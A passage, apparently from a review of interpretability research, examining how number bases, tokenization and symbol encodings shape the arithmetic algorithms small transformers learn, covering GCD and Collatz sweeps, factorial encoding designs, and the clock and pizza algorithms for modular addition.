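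|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 001 | 25% | 3 |
| (2, 1) | 1011 | 37.5% | 11 |
| (1, 2), (3, 1) | 1101, 00111 | 56.3% | 5, 13 and six other odd bases |
| (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 00101, 10011, 101111 | 71.9% | 7, 21 and nine other odd bases |

Each network got either over 95% or under 1% of the inputs in a class right, and the networks for all bases learned the classes in the same order. For example, the networks for bases 15 and 17 both scored about 82%. On the same 100,000 inputs, both were right on 80,997 and both were wrong on 16,955.

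The wrong answers also followed a pattern. For k = 1, the base-27 network had learned to do at most three halvings. For the input 53, the first loop gives 80, and four halvings then give the correct answer, 5. Under this pattern, the network would halve only three times and answer 10. About three quarters of its errors were exactly a power of two times the right answer. When the first loop was longer than any it had learned, the network usually answered as if k were the largest value it had learned and k′ were 1.

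The base had some effect on these errors. Correct answers are always odd, so in an even base they end in an odd digit, and the outputs of the even-base networks almost always did too. Instead of an exact multiple of the right answer, these networks wrote an odd number close to that multiple. In base 26, the difference was 1, 13 or 13² in 80% of such errors.

### Why the two sweeps differ

In the GCD sweep with uniform data, the base determined which divisors the network learned. In the Collatz sweep, it mainly affected how fast and how much the network learned. This is probably because a number's last digits reveal different divisors in different bases, whereas the loop lengths depend on the last binary digits of n, regardless of the base used to write it. In even bases, the last digit reveals part of that binary ending.

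The shared order might also come from the training data, since short loops are the most common in every base and networks tend to learn common cases first. When Charton and Narayanan made long first loops more frequent, odd-base networks scored close to zero, while even-base networks still reached at least 80% with a log-uniform frequency of k. More balanced data narrowed the gap between bases for GCD but widened it for Collatz.

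It is still unclear how odd-base networks recognise binary endings, since the last binary digits depend on all the digits of an odd-base numeral. Charton and Narayanan suspected that the networks first convert the input to binary, so they trained 108 networks to translate numbers between bases. Only eight reached 98% accuracy, all for pairs in which one base is a multiple of the other, such as 4 and 8 or 12 and 24. They concluded that conversion is too hard to explain the result. But their test required every digit of numbers up to 10¹², which have as many as 40 binary digits. Recognising the common Collatz classes takes only the last few, so a partial conversion seems possible.

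### Predicting the easy bases in advance

A follow-up, *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026), used a simpler task and made its predictions before training. It trained transformers on one Collatz step (n/2 for even n, 3n + 1 for odd n) and tested how many distinct training integers each base needs for 90% accuracy on new integers.

The prediction came from carries. Computing 3n + 1 by hand means tripling each digit and adding the carry from the digit below, which is 0, 1 or 2. In base 6, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, all of which produce a carry of 2. In base 8, the same results produce carries of 1, 2 and 2, so a change in the lowest digit can travel through several places. For a random digit, each incoming carry gives a probability distribution over outgoing carries. The paper's carry measure, η₁, is the largest total-variation distance (half the sum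 of the absolute differences) between any two of these distributions. It is zero when 3 divides the base b, and 1/b for the other bases in the experiment.

Shorter inputs might also make a base easier, so Gomezjurado Gonzalez included bases for which numeral length and the carry measure predict different results. Base 6 has longer numerals than base 8 but a lower carry measure.

| Base | Digits in 200,000 | Carry measure | Integers needed (mean of two seeds) |
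|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 410 |
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 1,701 |
| 24 | 4 | 0 | 2,025 |
| 16 | 5 | 1/16 | 5,464 |
| 8 | 6 | 1/8 | 6,229 |
| 2 | 18 | 1/2 | 7,329 |

All three planned comparisons supported the carry explanation, by margins far larger than the differences between seeds. A second experiment replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, for which the carry measure is zero when 5 divides the base. Base 6 then needed about 10,000 integers, while base 10 needed fewer than 500. The difficulty of a base therefore depends on how it fits the operation, not on whether it is a multiple of 3. The carry measure doesn't explain why base 6 needs fewer integers than bases 12 and 24. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that this order follows the number of digit symbols, but had not predicted it.

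Networks in every base came within about 0.1% of full accuracy with 64,000 training integers. The result is good evidence that the base affects how much data a network needs, but it doesn't show whether the final algorithms differ. They may well differ, because a base-6 network can compute each output digit from a few neighbouring input digits, which a base-8 network sometimes cannot do.

### From answers to algorithms

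Wrong answers can rule out an algorithm. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method of repeated division, gets every GCD right in any base, so a network that answers 5 for 30 and 45 is not using it. Two networks that give different answers also cannot be following exactly the same steps. The GCD sweep is therefore good evidence that the base changes the learned algorithm when the training data are uniform. This conclusion depends on the level of detail, because one could also describe all the networks as using the same algorithm, a search for the largest known common divisor, with a different list of divisors in each base.

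Matching answers are much weaker evidence. A binary GCD network could count the zeros at the end of each number and take the smaller count, or it could compare both numbers from the right, one position at a time, until either has a 1. Both methods give the same answer on every input. This problem has arisen in practice with modular addition, for which researchers found the clock algorithm and later a second one called pizza (Nguyen, 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock*). In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained networks to extract a chosen digit of a number in a chosen base. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of number and base, and Darade and Thorat treated this as the starting point for causal tests.

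Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a probe could read the remainder modulo 8 perfectly from an untrained base-8 network, because this remainder is the input's last digit. Comparing probe accuracy across bases therefore requires a baseline from an untrained network and one from the raw digits.

Charton's rules also require the network's answers to stay the same for a while. When all GCDs were equally common in training, a base-10 network answered 1 for pairs with no common factor at one epoch, 11 or 19 at the next, and then 73. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% between the first two of these epochs. Yet the network kept grouping the same pairs together and changed only the answer it gave each group. These groups are probably a better basis than accuracy for comparing encodings.

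Repeated test questions can create a false pattern. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) found that a partly trained network answered 19 on all 10,012 test questions whose correct answer was 91, but only 512 of the questions were distinct. In a larger set without duplicates, the most common answer was 1. The paper also compared four bases and found that networks did better with 999 and 1000 than with the primes 1013 and 1279, but it reports results for only one seed.

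Most of these studies are weak in that they have few runs per base. Charton reports the best of three or six runs, which favours bases whose results vary more. Charton and Narayanan's main sweep has one network per base. They report 70.2% for base 7 in that sweep, but 36.9% for the baseline in their experiment on training distributions. Both figures are close to levels in the table above, so the two runs may have stopped at different stages. The advantage of even bases holds across dozens of networks and is much more reliable than the ranking of individual odd bases.

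The sweeps also change the input and output encodings together, so they can't show which one is responsible. One of Charton and Narayanan's experiments suggests that the output matters a lot. They kept the input digits but changed the output from the Collatz successor to the two loop lengths. Odd-base networks always answered that both lengths were 1 and so never exceeded 25% accuracy, although several had exceeded 80% on the original task, which seems harder.

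If a task's answer doesn't depend on the number base, an experimenter can vary the input alone. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, used such a task, computing the Möbius function of n. The function is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The networks read n as its remainders on division by the first 100 primes and chose one of these three values. The outputs could stay the same if n were written in decimal or binary instead.

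## Experiments that vary one part of the encoding

A factorial experiment can separate the effects of the input and output encodings. It varies two or more factors and trains networks under every combination of their settings. For example, a 2 × 2 design has two input encodings and two output encodings, which give four combinations.

The main effect of a factor is how much its setting changes the outcome, averaged over the settings of the other factor. The interaction is how much this effect changes when the other factor changes. If digit tokens in the question help only networks that also write digits, the two factors interact, and the main effect of the input describes neither group of networks well.

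### Crossing the input and output encodings

Baeumel and colleagues used a 2 × 2 design for three-digit addition, varying the input and output encodings independently. The question and the answer could each have either one token per digit or one token per number.

The arms matched closely in most other respects. All networks had four layers, about 3.4 million weights and the same joint vocabulary. They learned from the same pool of 500,500 questions with a sum of at most 999. The training program drew the sum first and then split it at random into two numbers, so every answer was equally common. Only errors on answer tokens counted towards the loss. In the main experiment, digits ran from the lowest place value to the highest, which lets a network compute each answer digit without using digits that come later in the numbers being added.

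For each arm, Baeumel and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 18 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training), for a total of 720 runs. They show training curves for the combination they considered best. Networks that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, whereas networks that wrote whole numbers reached lower accuracy and failed to converge for some seeds. Networks with the same output encoding had similar curves, even when their input encodings differed. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the output encoding drives the differences in performance, training and internal representations, and that the input encoding matters little.

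They attribute this to the training signal. A network that writes 579 instead of 578 as a single token gets no credit for the two correct digits, while a digit answer has a separate loss for each digit. This is plausible, but a digit answer also gives the network three passes instead of one, and in each pass it can read the digits that came before. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could train a network to predict all three digits at once from the equals sign, with separate output scores for each digit. That network would get the digit-by-digit signal without the extra passes.

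### Main effects and interaction

Baeumel and colleagues also report the accuracy of the checkpoints (saved states of a network) they chose for probing, which were the five most accurate in each arm. When they repeated the experiment with the highest digit first, they chose four per arm. The table gives the mean accuracy on complete answers and the effects calculated from it.

| | Lowest digit first | Highest digit first |
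|---|---|---|
| Digit/digit | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digit/whole | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Whole/digit | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Whole/whole | 0.853 | 0.899 |
| Main effect of digits in the answer | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Main effect of digits in the question | 0.075 | 0.029 |
| Interaction | 0.122 | 0.058 |

With the lowest digit first, the main effect of the output encoding on accuracy is (1.000 + 0.986)/2 − (0.989 + 0.853)/2 = 0.072, and the main effect of the input encoding is (1.000 + 0.989)/2 − (0.986 + 0.853)/2 = 0.075. Writing the answer as digits raised accuracy by 0.133 when the question used whole numbers but by only 0.011 when it used digits. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 0.122.

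On this measure, the input encoding mattered about as much as the output encoding. Using digits for either the input or the output brought accuracy to nearly 99%, and only the networks with whole numbers for both did much worse. The repeat with the highest digit first fits the paper's conclusion better, because there the output encoding had more than twice the effect of the input encoding.

The accuracies don't settle which side matters more. The difference between the two main effects equals the difference in accuracy between the two mixed arms. Digit/whole was ahead of whole/digit by 0.003 in the main experiment but behind by 0.044 in the repeat. The whole/whole arm gives a rough idea of how much of this could be noise. Its learning problem was the same in both experiments, because reversing the digits of a single-token number only renames the token, yet its accuracy differed by 0.046.

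The interaction depends on the scale of measurement. In the main experiment, the error rates were 14.7% for whole/whole, 1.4% for whole/digit and 1.1% for digit/whole. Digits in the answer cut errors by a factor of about 10, and digits in the question by a factor of about 13. If these factors multiplied, digit/digit networks would have an error rate of about 0.1%, or one error per 1,000 questions. The five digit/digit networks made no errors on their 500 questions. There may therefore be no interaction when effects are measured as ratios of error rates, and the large interaction in accuracy may arise only because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

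These accuracies also come from only the best few of 180 runs per arm, selected on the same 500 questions used to measure accuracy, so they are weak evidence about a typical run. All the chosen checkpoints from the mixed arms had a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate used for the published curves. Three of the whole/whole checkpoints have the same learning rate, weight decay, seed and training step as three digit/digit checkpoints. This would be a strange coincidence, so it may be a copying error. A better outcome measure for this design would be the fraction of each arm's 180 runs that reach, say, 95% accuracy, which can be calculated from the existing 720 runs.

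### Wrong digits and internal digits

The errors suggest that the input encoding affected more than the error rate. The five whole/whole networks gave 368 wrong answers, and the units digit was wrong in 358 of them. They got the hundreds digit right 96% of the time, as one would expect from networks that compute only the approximate size of the sum. The digit/whole networks, which had the same output encoding, gave 27 wrong answers, and the units digit was wrong in only 5. More than half of these 27 errors came from one network, so the pattern is tentative, but it's hard to reconcile with the view that networks with the same output encoding behave alike.

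Baeumel and colleagues used linear probes at the equals sign to look for the answer's digits inside the networks. They trained a separate probe for each digit at each layer on a sample of 5,000 questions. With the lowest digit first, only the units digit was clearly readable in networks that write one digit at a time. In networks that write the whole number at once, all three digits became readable by the last layer.

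Part of this result is almost inevitable, because a network that has to write 578 as one token must have determined all three digits by then. It is more informative that networks that write one digit at a time don't compute later digits early when the current digit doesn't require it. This fits what Baeumel and colleagues call the minimal computation hypothesis, that networks compute what the current output token requires and are under no direct pressure to compute more.

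With the highest digit first, when a network needs the carries before it writes anything, the probes did find later digits, but much more clearly in one arm than in the other:

| Accuracy of probes at the equals sign | Digit/digit | Whole/digit |
|---|---|---|
| Second answer digit, lowest digit first | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Second answer digit, highest digit first | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Third answer digit, lowest digit first | 0.10 | 0.18 |
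| Third answer digit, highest digit first | 0.13 | 0.56 |

These two arms use the same output encoding and differ only in their input encoding. The gaps of 0.40 and 0.43 are therefore large effects of the input encoding on the networks' internals. Baeumel and colleagues discuss why accuracy rises in both arms but not why it rises so much more in one.

One possible reason is that a network that reads digits can detect a carry without computing the next answer digit. In 347 + 258, the carry into the hundreds column depends only on whether 47 + 58 is more than 99. A network that reads whole numbers may compute the entire sum at once. That would be a difference in algorithm, but probes alone can't establish it, and the study included no causal interventions.

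Different kinds of probe also gave different results on the same networks. A probe that looks for digits arranged around a circle failed on whole/whole networks, although those networks were right about 85% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer found the tens and hundreds digits in the middle layers of whole/digit networks, where the linear probe found nothing. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the hidden-layer probe was partly doing the addition itself.

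### Tokenization in published comparisons

Crossed designs require training from scratch, because ordinary language models use one tokenizer for both input and output. Comparing existing models therefore mixes differences in ability with differences in both encodings. For example, Llama 3 has single tokens for numbers up to 999, while Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 split numbers into digits.

For their survey of 120 papers, Baeumel and colleagues searched the main and findings tracks of the ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL conferences for titles with "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic", and kept the papers in which language models solve numerical problems. Then they checked every mention of tokens in each paper and looked up the models' tokenizers.

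Of the 109 papers that didn't mention how numbers were split, 83 made the unacknowledged comparisons described earlier, 20 used only one type of model, and 6 used a model whose tokenizer is undisclosed. Of the 11 papers that did mention it, only 3 compared models of both types and discussed what this meant for the comparison. None of the 11 treated tokenization as a choice about the output.

The survey is good evidence that researchers rarely report this choice, but it doesn't show that the 83 comparisons are wrong. Baeumel and colleagues say the effect could be anywhere from negligible to decisive. They annotated the papers themselves, and their search by title misses papers that test arithmetic alongside other tasks.

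### Single-token and multi-token addition

Fu and colleagues varied how many tokens a number takes. They trained 12-layer transformers with about 320 million weights on addition, using a tokenizer that gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token and splits longer numbers into chunks of up to three digits. The numbers to add had one to nine digits in the multi-token condition, while all numbers and sums were at most 999 in the single-token condition. They trained models in each condition with both AdamW and the newer optimizer Muon, using two seeds per combination, for eight runs in total.

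They looked for periodic representations, such as an embedding in which some quantity repeats every ten numbers. They used a Fourier transform to split the embeddings of 0 to 999 into waves of different periods, then measured the strength of each wave. They also used the remainder probes described earlier, because a strong wave does not guarantee that numbers with different remainders are easy to separate.

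With multi-token numbers, both optimizers produced strong waves at the same periods, and the networks learned to add without a grokking phase. A probe that placed the embeddings around a circle identified a number's remainder modulo 10 with 84% accuracy. With single-token numbers, the same kind of probe reached 11%, about chance, and the waves differed between optimizers and seeds. One AdamW run generalised, with test accuracy jumping after 1.5 to 2 billion training tokens, while the other never fully fitted its training examples. The encoding and the optimizer thus interacted here too, since the optimizer made a clear difference only with single-token numbers.

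Fu and colleagues explain the result as follows:

1. Take the sum 123,456 + 654,789. The lowest chunks add up to 456 + 789 = 1,245, so the network has to write 245 and carry 1.
2. In general, each output chunk is cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000, where γᵢ is the incoming carry, 0 or 1. Every output token is therefore the answer to an addition modulo 1000.
3. The networks use the same vectors for input and output tokens, so the pressure to produce these answers also shapes the input embeddings.
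4. Periods that divide 1000, such as 2, 5 and 10, are useful for addition modulo 1000.
5. In the single-token arm, no sum exceeds 999, so nothing ever wraps around. The same examples are also correct modulo 1111, and they favour no particular period.

Nanda and colleagues' single-token network for modular addition arranged numbers around circles, which supports the idea that wrapping around is important. It also shows that a single-token encoding doesn't prevent periodic representations. Splitting numbers into several tokens changes the subtask the network must solve to produce each output token, which again suggests that the output encoding matters.

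Step 4 makes periods 2, 5 and 10 plausible but doesn't derive them. Fu and colleagues argue that the training pressure gives the embeddings high total wave strength at period 1000 and its fractions, and that the periods dividing 1000 must then be present too. But for 1,000 embeddings, this total includes every possible wave, so it's high whenever the embeddings differ from each other, whichever periods are present.

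### Number range and repetition

The two arms of this experiment differed in how often questions repeated and in the range of numbers, as well as in the number of tokens. The single-token arm had about 500,000 distinct questions, and each network saw the whole set about 1,000 times. The multi-token arm had so many possible questions that exact repeats must have been rare among the longer numbers. A network can memorise a small set of questions that it sees repeatedly, so repetition could explain why the single-token networks generalised late or not at all. The ranges of numbers differed by a factor of a million.

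An experiment in the paper's appendix addresses both problems. Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One cut numbers into three-digit chunks, and the other gave most numbers a single token. The periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared only with the three-digit chunks. The range of numbers was the same with both tokenizers, so it can't fully explain the original result.

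However, this comparison increases the vocabulary from about 1,000 number tokens to as many as a million. At the main experiment's embedding width of 1,024, a million tokens would need about a billion embedding weights, three times the size of the original network. Each token would also appear far less often in training. Fu and colleagues don't say whether the network with six-digit tokens learned to add, or how many seeds they used. If it never learned to add, the missing periods are not evidence about the algorithm a successful single-token network would use.

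A simpler test would keep the encoding the same and change the task. Every network would use one token for each number from 0 to 999, but some would train on ordinary sums and others on sums modulo 1000. Both groups could train mostly on the same pairs, with some pairs whose sum exceeds 999 added for the modular group. If periods that divide 1000 appear only in the modular group, wrapping around is the likely cause.

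These experiments also provide little evidence about the algorithms the networks learn. The probes and Fourier transforms describe the embeddings, but the paper doesn't causally test how the networks use them to add. Two seeds per combination are too few to estimate how often a single-token network generalises (a later section covers how many runs such claims need).

### Addition in bases 10, 15 and 16

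Fu and colleagues also trained networks on six-digit addition in three bases. In base 10, probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly, and in base 15 they did the same for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, no probe did better than chance, and the strongest waves had seemingly arbitrary periods.

The proposed explanation uses the Chinese remainder theorem. A number's remainder modulo 10 follows from its remainders modulo 2 and 5, and a network can add each of these separately. The same method works for 15 = 3 × 5 but not for 16 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, because the theorem requires factors that share no divisor greater than 1.

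This doesn't fit well with the explanation for multi-token numbers. If periods appear because they divide the size of a chunk, base 16 should produce the periods 2, 4, 8 and 16. The remainder theorem also doesn't explain why parity is missing. In base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is even depends only on whether the two numbers are even, so a base-16 network could solve at least this one simple subproblem separately.

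Testing more bases could check the explanation. If it's correct, bases that are powers of a single prime, such as 9, 25 and 27, should behave like base 16, while 12, 14 and 18 should behave like bases 10 and 15. Base 16 is the only prime power in the experiment, so its result might be due to something else about the base or that run, such as the size of the vocabulary. Fu and colleagues don't specify how many digits each token held, but three-digit chunks would mean 1,000 tokens in base 10 and 4,096 in base 16.

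### Symbols that change meaning in every sequence

The experiments described so far keep each symbol's meaning fixed during training. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) let the meanings change. Its networks worked with groups, which are sets with an operation that follows certain rules. The training data came from two kinds of group, addition modulo n for n from 3 to 10 and the symmetries of the equilateral triangle, square and regular pentagon.

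Each training sequence listed 200 facts such as "pq = r", written with 16 letters. The program assigned letters to group elements at random for every sequence, so p might stand for 1 in one sequence and 7 in the next. The network had to infer from the earlier facts how the letters combine. The main network had four layers with eight attention heads each and reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on questions whose answer it couldn't copy from an earlier fact. It also did well on groups of eight elements that were not in its training data.

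Todd and colleagues then asked which rules could produce these answers. They wrote a program for each of five rules and counted how many questions it could solve that the rules above it could not. They also built test questions for each rule.

| Rule | Share of random questions | Share when copying is impossible | Network's accuracy on questions built for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 67.9% | – | 100% |
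| Copy the fact with its two letters swapped | 12.1% | – | 98% |
| Use the identity element | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% |
| Cancel impossible answers | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% |
| Combine facts through associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60% |

(The shares are averages over sequences of different lengths, and the accuracies are for sequences with 50 facts.)

Suppose a group's three elements are written p, q and r, and the input contains "pp = q" and "pr = p". The second fact shows that r is the identity, the element that leaves every other element unchanged, as 0 does in addition. The answer to "rq =" must therefore be q. The answer to "pq =" follows from cancellation, the rule that combining p with two different elements must give two different results. Since q and p are already the results of "pp" and "pr", the answer must be r.

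Causal interventions confirmed that the network uses several of these rules. When Todd and colleagues moved the output of a single attention head from a sequence with a copyable answer to one without, the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also copied answers from facts with the two letters swapped, even in groups where the swap changes the result.

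For identity questions, one head raised the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowered the score of the letter it detected as the identity. When Todd and colleagues triggered the first step by pushing the activations in one direction, the network answered with one of the question's letters 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the network answered with the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time.

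For cancellation, they found one set of 16 directions in the activations for the letters in the group and another for the letters that earlier facts rule out. Swapping either set between two sequences changed the answer as predicted in over 99% of cases, though for the ruled-out letters this was true only when identity questions were excluded. These swaps are much stronger evidence about an algorithm than the probes in the addition studies. The researchers analyzed one network in detail, but other runs had similar loss and accuracy curves.

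### A change of task as well as encoding

Todd and colleagues contrast these rules with the circular representations that earlier studies found in networks with fixed symbols. They conclude that the structure of the task affects which strategy a network learns. The groups are the same and only the use of symbols differs, but this changes the task rather than the encoding. An encoding is a fixed rule for writing the items of a task, and here the rule changes with every sequence. When symbols are fixed, "pq =" always has the same answer, and a network can store it in its weights. When they change, the answer depends on the facts that come before, so the network has to compute a different function that takes those facts as part of its input.

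Todd and colleagues also did not report training their network on the same sequences with letters whose meanings stay fixed. The earlier networks, such as the one Nanda and colleagues studied, answered isolated questions about a single operation, so they had no earlier facts to copy from. Copying solves about 80% of random questions in the new task, so a network with fixed symbols might also learn to copy. Some of the difference between the strategies may therefore come from the long lists of facts and the mixture of groups.

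Changing the symbols should still matter, because if p is equally likely to stand for any element, its embedding can't usefully store a position on a circle. The network could in principle build a circle from the facts in each sequence, but it can't run the clock algorithm on positions stored in its embeddings. It remains an open question what the same network would do if its embeddings could store those positions.

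A fixed-symbol arm needs a larger vocabulary of at least 76 symbols, because the training groups have 76 elements between them and each element needs its own permanent symbol. Giving the changing-symbol arm the same 76 would keep the vocabularies equal. An experimenter could then prepare K random assignments of symbols to elements and draw one for each sequence. At K = 1 every symbol has a fixed meaning, and with a very large K the task is nearly the one Todd and colleagues used. Intermediate values would show whether networks switch from stored positions to rules such as cancellation at some value of K, or use both at once.

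## Repeated training across seeds, architectures and hyperparameters

Researchers have to judge an encoding effect against the variation between runs that share an encoding. They have studied this variation most closely in modular addition with one token per number, where modest changes to the architecture seemed to affect which of two algorithms, the clock or the pizza, a network learned.

### The clock algorithm

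The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found, places each number a on a circle at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets the spacing between consecutive numbers. The embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the network adds two numbers by adding their angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

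Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

An example is 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12, with k = 1 as on an ordinary clock. Here 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866, and 7 is at 210°, with cosine −0.866 and sine −0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is the point for 3, at 90°. The score is 1 for the answer 3 and 0.87 for its neighbours 2 and 4. Trained networks use several circles with different values of k, and adding up their scores widens this gap.

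### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second method that starts from the same circles. The network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 7, the midpoint is (−0.683, −0.683), in the direction of 225°. For 1 and 2, which also sum to 3, it lies in the direction of 45°. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 3 are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to identify which line the midpoint is on. The areas closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

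Midpoints on opposite sides of the centre must give the same answer, and absolute values make this possible. For a midpoint (x, y), the difference |x| − |y| is roughly the cosine of twice its angle, and |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2 is roughly the sine. Both are scaled by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 + 7, the two values are 0 and 0.966, which again give an angle of 90° and the answer 3.

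The distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. The worst case is two numbers on opposite sides, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. A prime modulus has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to tell apart. Using several circles helps, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

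The clock algorithm multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other, which an attention layer can do because its attention weights depend on the input. The pizza algorithm needs absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute. One unit outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other had constant attention, which mixes the two numbers in the same way for every input. They used two metrics:

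- Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity between the gradients for the first and the second number. The pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are the same and the metric is 1. The clock's gradients generally differ.
- Distance irrelevance uses the scores of the correct answers. It is the standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that the scores depend mostly on the distance between the numbers, as the pizza's do.

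Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. For single circles isolated in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

### Attention, width and initialisation

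To look for a transition between the pizza and clock algorithms, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate, which runs from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention. They trained one-layer networks with random attention rates and, in a second experiment, random widths between 32 and 512. Low attention rates produced pizzas and high ones produced clocks, with a sharp transition at a fixed width of 128. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks. The researchers attribute this to the network relying more on whichever of its attention and linear layers is stronger.

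In networks with a single hidden layer and no attention, concatenating the two embeddings gave very different results from adding them. Deeper transformers more often learned embeddings that did not form circles. One network with ordinary attention showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared, so the stage of training also matters.

Two of the experiments changed the encoding slightly. One added an equals sign after the two numbers, and the other gave the second number its own set of 59 tokens. Both showed much the same transition from pizza to clock, which suggests that the transition doesn't depend on such details. However, neither change gave the network any information about a number's digits.

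The effect of initialisation is less clear. The paper's abstract lists it among the causes of different algorithms, but each run in the sweeps had both new starting weights and a new attention rate, so the sweeps can't separate the two effects. A direct test would be to train perhaps 50 networks at one attention rate near the transition, varying only their starting weights. The main plots also leave out runs that didn't reach 100% validation accuracy and runs without circular embeddings, so they don't show the full distribution of outcomes.

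This transition could confound encoding experiments because digit tokens require heavier use of the attention layer. If networks trained on digit tokens learned the clock algorithm and networks trained on single tokens learned the pizza algorithm, the cause might be the heavier use of attention rather than the arithmetic information in the digits.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem, described earlier for base 10, needs a modulus with suitable factors. A prime such as 59 has none, but a network can use circles to narrow down the answer in a similar way.

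The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed had one circle with k = 17 and another with k = 3. Neighbouring numbers are 7 apart on the first circle, because 17 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59, and 20 apart on the second. If the answer is 30, the first circle gives high scores to 16, 23, 30, 37 and 44, and the second to 49, 10, 30, 50 and 11, so only 30 gets a high score from both. Clock and pizza networks both combine circles this way and differ only in how they compute the scores for each circle.

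Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that the two kinds of network are also nearly the same inside. They modelled the input to each unit in the first MLP layer as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed for each unit. If φ = ψ in every unit, the layer receives only the sum of the two circle points, as in the pizza. If φ and ψ vary independently, it receives both points separately. In neither case does it receive the point for a + b, which a clock would already have computed.

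They then downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the units in each network that used one circle. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in these units' inputs and formed the pizza pattern. They also trained hundreds of new networks. In the networks with either kind of attention, most units had nearly equal φ and ψ, whereas networks that joined the embeddings end to end kept the two points separate.

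This is strong evidence that the published clock network is not a pure clock. The claim that the two kinds of network are nearly the same is less well supported. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that some units in networks with ordinary attention also have a term that depends on a + b, as a clock's would. They conclude that the two kinds are very close under all metrics, yet in their table they describe the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong". They are right that the older metrics overlap between the two architectures and so can't classify every network, but overlapping distributions can still differ.

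### Fixing the level of description

Whether a clock and a pizza count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Level of description | Comparison of an ideal clock and an ideal pizza |
|---|---|
| Answers | Same, if each has enough circles |
| Overall strategy | Same: both combine several circles to find one answer |
| Steps within a circle | Different: one multiplies, the other takes absolute values |
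| Choice of circles | Can differ even between two clocks |

An experimenter who chooses the level of comparison after seeing the results can nearly always find a difference between two encodings, or a match. Experimenters should therefore fix the level before the main runs, along with the tests and thresholds that assign each network to a category. The right threshold is not obvious. For example, Zhong and colleagues describe a distance irrelevance of 0.5 as the usual border between pizzas and clocks, but used 0.6 to draw their transition line.

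In encoding experiments, it is probably best to start by comparing the networks' overall strategies. A switch from adding by rotation to adding with carries, or the reverse, would be a substantial change at this level. The steps within a circle are a reasonable second outcome to compare if the experimenter announces it in advance. Which circles or attention heads a network uses is too fine a detail, because it can vary between seeds under the same encoding.

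### Two algorithms for tracking state

The list of categories also needs to include one for unexpected algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to predict the final order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. They described four possible algorithms and the results that probes and activation patching should give for each.

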